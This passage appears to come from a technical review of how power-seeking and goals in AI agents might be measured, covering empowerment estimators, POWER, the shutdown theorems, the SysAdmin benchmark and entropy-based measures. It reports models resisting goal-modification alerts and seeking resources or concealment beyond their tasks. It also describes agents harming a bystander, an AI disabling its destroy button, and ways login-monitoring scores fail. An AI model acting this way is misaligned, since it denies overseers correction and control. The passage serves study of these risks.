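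The retail models completed only 3–7% of their tasks, and the smaller ones made many different invalid requests. Different mistakes produce different error messages, and the estimator treats each message as a new state. If an agent chooses at random among four misspelt commands, and each error message repeats the misspelling, the agent's action provides 2 bits of information about the next state, even though the agent has achieved nothing. A stronger model that makes the same correct request every time scores zero for that step.

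A pooled correlation can hide such a reversal. If every airline score and reward were higher than every retail one, the pooled correlation would still be 0.77 with perfect agreement between scores and rewards in one domain and perfect disagreement in the other. The reported correlation of 0.71 rests on only six points, and the researchers call it descriptive.

The rewards are also a poor guide to capability, so a measure could correlate perfectly with them and still be of little use for telling which model is more capable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests are deliberately impossible and leaving the bookings alone counts as success. The Qwen models passed 28–34%. On the retail tasks, the same paper gives the do-nothing agent 6.0%,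 while *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counts 5 of 115 tasks, or 4.3%. The Qwen models did about as well. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used different software to run the agents, o3 passed only 20% of 50 airline tasks and GPT-4.1 passed 16%, both less than the small Qwen models.

### Is it more than counting variety?

If varied errors and stray web pages can raise the score, effective empowerment might be just a complicated measure of variety. Song and colleagues compared it with five simpler quantities, and the table gives each one's rank correlation with reward.

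| Quantity | WebArena | Tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of the states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of the actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Distinct states as a share of those visited | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Effective empowerment has the highest correlation in both columns and is the only quantity that is clearly positive in both. This is only weak evidence that it captures more than variety. In tau-bench, the entropy of the states visited correlates just as strongly with reward, but negatively, and effective empowerment's lead in WebArena is based on 16 combinations that share the same four models and four sites.

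One remedy for misleading variety is to count only the parts of the state that matter. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, warn that an agent can otherwise score highly by controlling meaningless things. They trained agents to maximise classical empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and counted only the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because control over those would include the ability to harm itself. The agents learnt to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. A similar restriction in tau-bench might count only changes to the customer database and ignore error messages. This would probably help, but someone would have to decide in advance which outcomes matter.

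### Logging in

To explore whether effective empowerment could help monitor agents, Song and colleagues looked at individual actions. WebArena normally logs the agent in to the shop's administration pages automatically. The researchers switched this off, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

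They then compared valid and invalid login details entered by the successful version of GPT-4o. Valid entries averaged 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094, a highly significant difference. The difference was not significant for usernames alone. The researchers suggest this is because a correct username achieves nothing without the right password, but there were also only 22 invalid usernames to compare. Their explanation also doesn't fit their finding that valid usernames, counted one by one, averaged 0.448 bits, more than twice the 0.210 bits for valid passwords.

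The formula offers a better explanation, because it scores an action by how much that action changes the agent's likely future compared with what the state alone implied. Once a valid username has been entered, a successful login is probably already likely, so entering the password scores lower.

This is a problem for monitoring, because as an agent gets better at breaking in, its successful break-ins score lower and its rare failures score higher. Suppose an agent is at a login page where the right password gives access and a wrong one locks it out permanently. If it enters the right password 75% of the time, a correct entry scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits and a wrong one scores log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. At 99%, the scores are 0.01 and 6.6 bits. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it could try again after a mistake, so a wrong entry barely changed its prospects. Estimation error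 also contributed, since the true average for invalid entries cannot be below zero.

It is also unclear whether logging in would stand out from ordinary work. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits per action in the normal Shopping Admin tasks, more than the 0.268 bits for entering valid login details, though the two figures come from different versions of the site and aren't strictly comparable. A monitor that flags unusually high scores needs to compare logging in with everything else the agent does, but the experiment compared valid entries only with invalid ones.

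Even if successful logins stood out, the score wouldn't show whether they were authorised. The agent's instructions named the page that listed the passwords, and it had to log in to do its work. An intruder who typed a stolen password would have the same effect on later states and could get the same score. By contrast, the benchmark in *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) counts an agent as seeking power only if it goes beyond what its task requires. Azarm and Wei found such behaviour in 0 to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. That judgement requires specifying the task, which EELMA leaves out by design.

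### Evidence of capability, but not of goals

Despite the small samples, effective empowerment is a reasonable rough indicator of capability. It fell when the researchers removed an agent's reasoning or made a game harder, and it rose with memory. Rewards moved in the same direction each time. These changes all affect how well an agent can carry out its instructions, so a measure of capability should detect them.

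The theory behind the method also concerns capability. Song and colleagues adapt the theorem of Myers and colleagues that links effective empowerment to average reward over many goals:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

E is effective empowerment, β is the rationality parameter from the Boltzmann formula, e is about 2.72, and J is the average reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. For a fixed β, quadrupling an agent's effective empowerment doubles the smallest J it can have. But β may differ between models, and nobody measured it in these experiments, so a model with higher effective empowerment could have a lower minimum J. The rewards in WebArena also don't include the bonus for unpredictability. For both reasons, the theorem makes the observed correlation plausible but doesn't imply it.

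These experiments don't show that the score can detect goals, because every agent had an assigned goal and the reward measured success at that goal. A test of goal detection would have to compare equally capable agents with different goals, which the researchers didn't do. For instance, it could compare one model given an instruction, one given none, and one secretly trained to pursue something else.

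They argue that a measure with no specified goal could reveal agents that are competently pursuing goals outside a benchmark's scope. Such an agent might have high effective empowerment but low reward. In these experiments, however, the agents with that combination were a model that had ended up on the wrong website and weak models that made various mistakes. An auditor who took the combination as a sign of a hidden goal would have suspected these confused agents.

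Song and colleagues acknowledge that high effective empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. They also note that having more options doesn't always bring more power, since one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. The score also doesn't measure influence over what people believe and do, which may be how a language model could gain the most power.

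### Later work

Later papers have cited or adapted the method, but no independent group appears to have repeated its experiments on language model agents. Yang and colleagues cite it as a way to measure the power of such agents. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) notes that the original work only looked for a correlation with reward, and trains language models to increase the empowerment of the people they assist. In a 2026 talk at Princeton University, Kincaid MacDonald proposed measuring empowerment over an agent's beliefs instead of its surroundings, to study tendencies such as fixating on one hypothesis.

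The closest thing to an outside test of EELMA is in robotics. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, adapted it to simulated tasks with continuous movements and used it as a baseline for their own method. Neither EELMA nor the other existing estimators worked well. The test was harder than the original in one respect, because they wanted to estimate the greatest influence available in each state and had only recordings of an unknown policy. They note that a particular policy's effective empowerment can be a very weak guide to that maximum. An auditor who has only logs of a deployed agent faces the same problem, because the logs may show how much influence the agent has exercised but can greatly understate how much it could exercise.

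All the language models in these experiments are several generations behind those of late 2026, and it is hard to predict how current agents would score. Current agents make fewer invalid requests and probably get lost less often, which should remove some of the misleading variety. They may also solve each task in much the same way every time, which would lower their effective empowerment as they become more capable. This may already be happening with o3, which often completed more tasks than GPT-4o but always scored lower on empowerment, though three models are too few to tell.

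## Having power and seeking it

Empowerment measures how many futures a system can bring about, regardless of their value. Turner and colleagues define POWER, which is closer to the everyday idea of power as the ability to get what one wants. POWER averages this ability over many things one might want.

### POWER and empowerment

A reward function R gives each state a reward. The optimal value V*_R(s) is the most reward an agent could collect by starting in state s and always choosing well. Later rewards count for less, because we multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. POWER is the average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

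POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a hallway has k doors, each leading to a room where the agent then stays forever. Each room has a random reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best room, whose reward averages k/(k+1), so that is the hallway's POWER. If the rooms are more than one step away, POWER approaches this value as γ approaches 1. The agent can reach whichever room it chooses, so the hallway's empowerment is log₂ k.

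| Lasting outcomes | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

The two measures rank these hallways in the same order, but going from 10 rooms to 100 doubles empowerment while adding only 0.08 to POWER. POWER is 0.5 even when there is no choice, because the one unavoidable outcome is worth 0.5 on average. A stone would therefore have a POWER of 0.5, so only differences in POWER can indicate influence.

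Empowerment and POWER rank situations differently when options differ in worth. Suppose one hallway leads to three rooms with rewards between 0 and 0.4, and another leads to two rooms with rewards between 0 and 1. The first hallway has more empowerment (1.58 bits against 1) but much less POWER (0.30 against 0.67). Extra options that are always equally good also add nothing to POWER. Three identical hotel rooms give a POWER of 0.5, the same as one room, although their empowerment is still 1.58 bits.

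POWER therefore avoids one weakness of empowerment but shares others, and someone has to choose the distribution of rewards. In the five-cell corridor with moves that never fail, POWER approaches 5/6 in every cell as γ approaches 1, just as four-step empowerment is the same in every cell. Like classical empowerment, POWER also doesn't depend on the system's own policy, so it can't show whether the system is seeking anything.

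### From power to power-seeking

Detecting power-seeking requires comparisons that neither formula contains. If an agent can enter a room with one lasting outcome through a red door or a room with three through a blue door, the blue door is the power-seeking choice by Turner and colleagues' definition, because it gives the agent a POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the red door.

If the agent's task was to fetch a parcel from behind the blue door, it had no alternative. The choice is suspicious only if there was a parcel behind each door and both were equally easy to fetch. Even then, a single choice could be chance. If the agent chose the blue door in ten different tasks of this kind, that would be unlikely to be chance, since an agent choosing at random would do so about once in a thousand times. But the agent might prefer blue, so the experimenter would also have to swap the rooms behind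 the doors. If the agent then switched to the red door, it would be choosing the room with more options.

### What the power-seeking theorems show

Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in many environments. In one example, an agent can shut itself down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. It can stay for good in four states: the shutdown state, one on the left and two on the right. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will shut down only if the shutdown state has the highest reward of the four.

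"Most" here refers to the variants of any given reward function, made by swapping which states get which rewards. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the two actions lead to separate regions, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across the variants. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so shutting down is usually the action with fewer futures.

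Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the variants in their example. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this bound to three-quarters. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately. They also concede that trained agents need not be approximately optimal, and they extend the results to many other decision-makers whose behaviour can be redirected towards different outcomes.

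The theorems show how goals lead to power-seeking, but an auditor has to infer from an agent's behavior whether it has a goal. In the example, an agent with a randomly chosen reward function avoids shutdown at least 75% of the time, while an agent that has no goal and picks one of the three moves at random avoids it 67% of the time. Seeing an agent avoid shutdown once is therefore very little evidence that it has a goal, since it multiplies the odds by between 1.1 and 1.5.

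In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorems support fears of AI systems disempowering humanity. One objection is that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it by any means available. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it. Another is that POWER is just the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it in order to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

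Another objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the agent can stay in any of Dreamland's 97 states and in only three states elsewhere, about 97% of reward functions would send it to Dreamland. Either telling agents about Dreamland would prevent the danger, or a sensible agent would see that its states hardly differ, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict behaviour. This is a strong objection to using either measure as a detector, because entering Dreamland, where POWER is 0.99 and empowerment is 6.6 bits, would count as a large gain in power under both.

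Thorstad also argues that we learn little about real agents by swapping their rewards. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could, in principle, have had the opposite values and robbed her, but it doesn't follow that this nearly happened. Training also doesn't assign rewards at random. This is right, but Thorstad has weaker evidence for being confident that capable models will learn suitable values. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. But a model's answers can differ from its behaviour, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5.

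*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that the claim that agents tend to seek power is partly true. Tarsney compares situations by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about in them. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no single ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals in every case.

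The proof uses an easily calculated example with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The table shows how much each option is worth to an easily pleased agent, which gets a reward of 1 from every outcome except one, and to a hard-to-please agent, which gets a reward of 1 from only one outcome. It also gives POWER for uniformly random rewards.

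| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an easily pleased agent | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Value to a hard-to-please agent | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| POWER | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

The option of ruling out an outcome has twice the empowerment of the other option, and both have the same POWER. Yet the two agents have clear and opposite preferences between them. Predicting which option a system will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

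Tarsney expects the theorems to be more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The theorems may have little predictive value for agents in a world with many powerful parties. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals. Training could make a system more or less inclined to seek power than an agent with random goals, so the theorems can't replace measuring what a trained system does.

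### A drive to keep options open

Turner and colleagues treat power as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that power-seeking can also come directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. In their formula for variational empowerment, the gap that closes as the agent learns is the divergence between its predictions of its own actions and the optimal policy:

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence from the optimal policy

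If two regions offer the same short-term reward, they say, an agent that seeks empowerment will prefer the one where it has more control.

But closing the gap doesn't give the agent more control. Suppose it stands at the right-hand end of the corridor, where its two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits, and the divergence is 0.5 bits. Its variational empowerment is then 1.08 bits, and learning raises this to 1.58 without the agent moving. To reach the corridor's maximum of 2.32 bits, it would have to walk to the middle, and nothing in the derivation implies that it will. The agent's objective also includes a penalty for the divergence, but according to an appendix to the paper, this doesn't change which policy is optimal. The fully trained agent will therefore prefer the region with more control only if the extra control brings more reward later, which is Turner and colleagues' explanation. The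 paper contains no experiments that might suggest otherwise.

Still, developers can build an agent with such a drive, like the motor that swings a pendulum upright to maximise its empowerment. If such an agent gathered power, that wouldn't show that it had any further purpose for the power. A high MEG score for an intermediate state wouldn't show whether the agent pursues that state for its own sake, either. One way to find out is to offer the agent something worth giving up options for. If there is a prize at the end of the corridor, an agent that values options as a means will leave the middle to collect it, whereas one that values only the options will stay.

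### Power beyond what the task requires

SysAdmin, the benchmark that Azarm and Wei published with a colleague in July 2026, tests for power-seeking by comparing an agent's actions with its task. It puts a language model in charge of an isolated Linux computer and assigns it ordinary maintenance jobs. The researchers define the minimum access and resources each job requires. The model may use anything up to that minimum, including administrator access if the job needs it, just as the agent in the login experiment needed a password. Going beyond the minimum counts as power-seeking if it falls into one of five categories, which include self-preservation, acquiring resources and concealing actions.

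The researchers tested seven models, each on 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases. After the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, the rate was 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.54% for GPT-5.2, 1.03% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.78% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, 0.28% for GPT-5 mini, and zero for Grok 4 Fast. The overall rate was no higher in the half of the runs where the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed too few tests.

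The highest rate is probably an overestimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a job and started the next one in the queue without instructions, guessing from the job's name what it involved. Azarm and Wei regard some of this as hallucination. The rate was also higher for harder tasks, at 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Even with a clear standard for what a task requires, it is hard to distinguish power-seeking from confusion or difficulty with the task.

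Another reason the rates are low is that the researchers did not count refusals to abandon a task. In some runs they sent the model a security alert, with the correct verification code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. The researchers recorded this separately as resistance to goal modification, although their list of power-seeking behaviours includes resisting oversight. The refusals may have been well meant. Opus took the alerts for attempts at manipulation because they arrived as ordinary user messages. But if the researchers had counted the refusals, they would have reported frequent resistance rather than rare power-seeking.

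The judge may also have missed cases. The reviewers checked 51 of the tasks it had passed as harmless, then an unstated number more, and assumed the rest were harmless too. Fifty-one clean checks alone are consistent with a miss rate of nearly 6%, which is higher than the corrected rate for any of the seven models. In a separate check, the judge flagged every run in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but such blatant cases are easier to spot.

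SysAdmin doesn't measure how much power an action brings, so deleting a log and taking over a server could each count as one case. It does compare actions with the task, which POWER and empowerment do not, and it would not count Dreamland as a source of power.

### When one party's gain is another's loss

An agent can gain influence without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and insist on them, more power for one person at least partly means less for others.

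Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant that helps a user affects a bystander. Some assistants maximised the user's effective empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped the user pursue it. The table shows the share of 100 random grids in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
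|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper counts any decrease, however small, so rates near 50% are hard to interpret. An assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would produce about the same rate. The 96% rate is far too high for that explanation. Assistants that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way. In other grids, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

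In the last row, both assistants had the same abilities, and therefore the same classical empowerment in any position. One harmed the bystander in 27% of grids and the other in 96%, so a score for the assistant alone would not have shown the difference. The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. This raised the bystander's score in 52% of the 106 grids in which helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

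Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring the power of everyone affected and making an AI system increase it. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g, allowing for their mistakes and for what others do, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of k goals has a power of log₂ k, the same as their empowerment. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Someone choosing between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, but someone choosing between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has none. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

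Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to people with little power when they combine the scores. Taking away a person's last yes-or-no choice outweighs any gain to someone who already has at least one such choice. They tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learnt to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being given the person's goal.

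A high score for human power doesn't rule out power-seeking by the AI. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI doing research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand and use, and so become more powerful than those people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses a toy model in which an AI can disable the buttons for pausing and destroying it. Under most settings, an AI that maximises human power leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose the AI's help if they pressed it.

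## Entropy production and causal path entropy

Entropy production measures how different a system's behaviour would look if time ran backwards. It describes what the system does, whereas empowerment and POWER describe what it could do. A film of a swinging pendulum looks much the same in reverse, but a film of an egg breaking looks absurd. Films of living things also look absurd in reverse, which has encouraged some physicists to look for the origins of purposeful behaviour in irreversibility.

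### Forward and reversed sequences

To calculate entropy production, we compare the probability of a sequence of states with the probability of the same sequence in reverse:

Σ = average of ln [P(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) / P(x_T, …, x₁, x₀)]

The average is over the sequences that the system produces. On the three-cell ring, where the walker steps clockwise with probability 0.8 and counterclockwise with probability 0.2, a clockwise lap is 0.8³/0.2³ = 64 times as likely as a counterclockwise one. Each clockwise step adds ln(0.8/0.2) to the logarithm and each counterclockwise step subtracts it, so the average is

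(0.8 − 0.2) ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83 nats per step

Ten steps of a film of the ring are typically enough to tell, with odds of about 4,000 to 1, whether the film is running forward or backward. A walker that went each way equally often would produce no entropy, while one that never went counterclockwise would produce an infinite amount, because the reverse of its path would be impossible.

The walker in the five-cell corridor uses the same two probabilities, but in the long run it produces no entropy. It spends 256/341 of its time in cell 5 and 64/341 in cell 4. Moves from 4 to 5 therefore make up 64/341 × 0.8 = 15% of its steps, and moves from 5 to 4 make up 256/341 × 0.2 = 15%. Moves between every other pair of neighbouring cells are also equally frequent in both directions, a condition called detailed balance. The corridor must satisfy it because it has no loops. After stepping from 4 to 5,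 the walker can't do so again until it has stepped back from 5 to 4, so the two counts never differ by more than one. On the ring, the walker can return to A without retracing its steps.

For physical systems, the same ratio of probabilities measures heat. Kolchinsky (2024) explains in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that when a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature makes a microscopic change, the logarithm of the forward probability over the reverse probability equals the entropy that the change adds to the surroundings. This holds only for a complete microscopic description. A coarser description gives a lower bound, which often underestimates the true dissipation by many orders of magnitude. For example, an observer who records only whether the ring walker is in cell A sees a record that is equally likely in both directions,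 and calculates zero instead of 0.83 nats. Similarly, a mouse in the corridor would burn food all day, but a record of its positions would not show this.

### Why living things produce entropy

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) estimated the minimum heat a bacterium must give off to copy itself. An *E. coli* bacterium in warm broth can become two bacteria in 20 minutes. The laws of physics also permit the reverse, in which one of the two cells turns back into the food it came from, but this is extremely unlikely. The less likely the reverse, the more entropy the forward process must produce. England estimated the probability of the reverse from how long protein bonds take to break on their own, about 600 years, and concluded that the bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat.

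England also derived a simple formula under which a replicator with growth rate g and decay rate δ must produce at least ln(g/δ) nats of entropy per copy. Kolchinsky argues that this cannot be a general law. The formula assumes that each copy decays back into its exact ingredients at a fixed rate, however many copies there are. For a population of n, the same reasoning gives a minimum of ln(g/δ) + ln n, which grows without limit, although making one copy produces only a finite amount of entropy. Real replicators can instead decay into waste products, and the rate of this decay has no fixed relation to the entropy produced in making them. The criticism does not undermine the more general principle that changes which are hard to reverse must produce entropy.

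England and colleagues then extended the idea to matter that doesn't copy itself, in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). If something keeps shaking a collection of particles, they may have to absorb energy from the shaking to get from one arrangement to another. If they then lose that energy as heat, they can't easily go back. Over time, they may end up in arrangements that are good at absorbing energy from that particular kind of shaking, and so look adapted to it. England calls this dissipative adaptation. It would explain how matter could look purposeful without a designer or natural selection, and it suggests that high dissipation might be a sign of agency.

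This argument has gaps. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that the underlying equation compares a path only with its own reversal. A path that absorbs and dissipates a lot of energy is more likely than its reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. If the ring had a door, for example, knowing that clockwise laps are 64 times as likely as counterclockwise ones wouldn't tell us whether the walker would leave through it. High dissipation can also be a sign of bad design. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) studies how cellular machinery uses or avoids dissipation, on the grounds that natural selection should favour machines that perform well.

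Where dissipative adaptation occurs, it produces structures that absorb energy, but absorbing energy is not the same as having goals. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) tries to connect the two. It argues that when some structures use the energy that others leave behind, energy becomes scarce, and the structures that last must become more efficient and eventually start to predict their surroundings. This is a prediction for future simulations, and there is now a theoretical reason to doubt it. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) calculated how much work an agent can extract from its environment. An agent that only reads a fixed series of inputs must predict them to be fully efficient. But when an agent's actions affect its next inputs, the agents that predict best are generally inefficient, and the most efficient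 ones must also forget.

### Goals as a local fall in entropy

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) connects goals with entropy in nearly the opposite way. Good players will get a football into the net wherever in the stadium it starts. Because many starting states lead to a few final ones, the entropy of the ball's position falls. Samengo argues that, conversely, whenever a system's entropy falls, an observer can describe its final states as its goal. An observer can therefore describe the stadium as a car's goal if the car gets there from any starting point and in any traffic, but a single trip isn't enough.

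The corridor walker meets this definition. If it starts in a random cell, the entropy of its position falls from 1.61 to 0.74 nats as it gathers near the right-hand end. If it is treated as a physical system at a fixed temperature, it adds 2.32 nats to its surroundings on the way, so total entropy rises by 1.45 nats. The walker therefore produces entropy while it pursues its goal, but only until it arrives. On the ring, a walker that starts in a random cell never stops producing entropy, although the entropy of its position stays at 1.10 nats.

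Whether entropy falls depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only to the left. If the system is the gas alone, its entropy falls, and the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking into the left chamber. If the system also includes the demon, whose memory records where every molecule came from, the total entropy stays constant and no goal appears, even though the molecules move in the same way. The boundary matters in the same way for a software agent that repairs many different broken programs. The entropy falls if we record only whether each program works at the end, but not if we also include the version history, which preserves every broken version.

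Samengo accepts that even a trivial fall in entropy is enough for someone to attribute a goal. On this view, a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl has a goal, and so does the speck of dust in the corridor. People don't attribute goals so freely, and Samengo's explanation is that they do it when they can't see where the order comes from, or find it too demanding to track, and when supposing a goal gives good predictions. That brings the account close to Dennett's intentional stance. The fall in entropy is then only one condition, and predictive success is mainly what distinguishes the football team from the marble.

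### Errors in both directions

MEG, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, agrees with Samengo about the two toy systems and disagrees with entropy production about both.

| | Long-run entropy production | Fall in entropy from a random start | MEG for goals about which cell to be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.83 nats per step | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0.87 nats | 0.29 nats for one step from the middle |

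The ring's MEG is zero for every utility function over the cells, provided the walker starts in a random cell. The walker is then equally likely to be in A, B or C at every later step, as it would be if it moved at random. Its expected utility is therefore the same as a random walker's, whatever utilities the cells have, so no utility function over the cells predicts its moves better than chance.

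Entropy production therefore gives a false alarm on the ring and misses the apparent goal in the corridor. The miss is more serious, because many goals involve reaching a state and staying there. A thermostat that holds a room at 20° and a robot that keeps a tray level could both produce records that look the same forward and backward in time.

The false alarm is more debatable, because the ring walker might be a guard on patrol whose goal is to keep going round. MEG could detect this goal, at 0.19 nats per step, but only if the auditor included clockwise steps among the possible targets. Entropy production has the advantage of detecting the circling without that guess, but it can't distinguish the guard from a leaf caught in an eddy, since it gives 0.83 nats for both.

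Entropy production may be more useful for detecting that an intervention has changed something. *Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (2026) estimates it from recorded trajectories and treats it as a measure of causal effect. In one experiment, an intervention changed a system's path but not where it ended up. Entropy production showed an effect, while a comparison of average outcomes showed none. An experimenter who moved the prize in the corridor could use a measure like this to check whether the walker's route had changed, but not whether the new route was a sensible way to reach the prize.

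### The heat from a processor

An auditor could also measure the entropy that an AI system physically produces, since nearly all the electricity that a processor uses ends up as heat. A processor that draws 700 watts in surroundings at 300 kelvin produces

700 / (300 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ nats per second

where 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin is Boltzmann's constant, which converts between physical units and nats. This number is almost useless for detecting goals. A trained network and one with random weights perform the same multiplications and additions, so the processor gives off almost the same heat for both.

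The heat depends mostly on how the chip works. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, and 700 watts could erase about 2.4 × 10²³ bits every second at that minimum. Fiderer and colleagues note that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, do simple decoding using energy within a factor of ten of this minimum, which makes them far more efficient than the best supercomputers. Moving a model to a chip that used half the power would halve its entropy production without changing its goals.

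Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, sets dissipation against what the system achieves with it. On this proposal, a system's intelligence is

χ = goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed

The denominator is the information, in nats, that the system permanently loses, as when a computer overwrites two different inputs with the same output. The work in the numerator includes distant effects, such as the work done by water when an agent sends a command that opens a dam. Fagan subtracts the work that would have been done anyway if the agent had been a passive object.

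Someone must then choose a filter that keeps only the effects relevant to the goal. If the supposed goal is to irrigate the fields below the dam, the filter leaves out the flooding of a village, whereas an auditor who suspected sabotage would keep the flooding and leave out the irrigation. The ratio thus measures how efficiently a system serves a goal that the auditor has already named. Fagan answers Samengo's question of where to draw the boundary by choosing the smallest one that makes the system most efficient, but efficiency depends on the filter, so the boundary does too.

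### Causal entropic forces

Causal path entropy has a similar name to entropy production but measures something else. It is the entropy of the trajectories open to a system over a fixed future horizon:

S(x) = −Σ P(path | x) ln P(path | x)

Here x is the present state, and the sum is over all paths that could follow. Entropy production measures how different a path is from its reverse, whereas path entropy measures how hard the path is to predict. A walker that is equally likely to step in either direction around the ring has zero entropy production, but its path entropy is 0.69 nats per step, the maximum for two options.

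Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent behaviour might result from a force that pushes a system in the direction in which its path entropy rises fastest. A parameter called the causal path temperature sets the strength of the force. They tested the idea in four simulations. In the first, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a box. In the second, it made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In the third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc trapped inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach, which neither could have done alone.

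The last two simulations imitate puzzles that test tool use and cooperation in chimpanzees, crows and elephants. Wissner-Gross and Freer believed that this was the first time a simple physical process had solved them, and suggested that the force might be the basis of a general and possibly universal model of adaptive behaviour. They explained the results informally, saying that the centre of the box is furthest from the walls and so leaves the most room for different paths, and that an upright pole is easier to send to any other angle than a hanging one.

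### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, a short response to the paper, argues that in the simplest of these simulations the force should be zero. If time passes in discrete steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. At each step, the forces on the system determine where it would go on average, and random noise spreads the possible results around that point in a bell curve. A bell curve with variance ν has an entropy of

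½ ln(2πeν)

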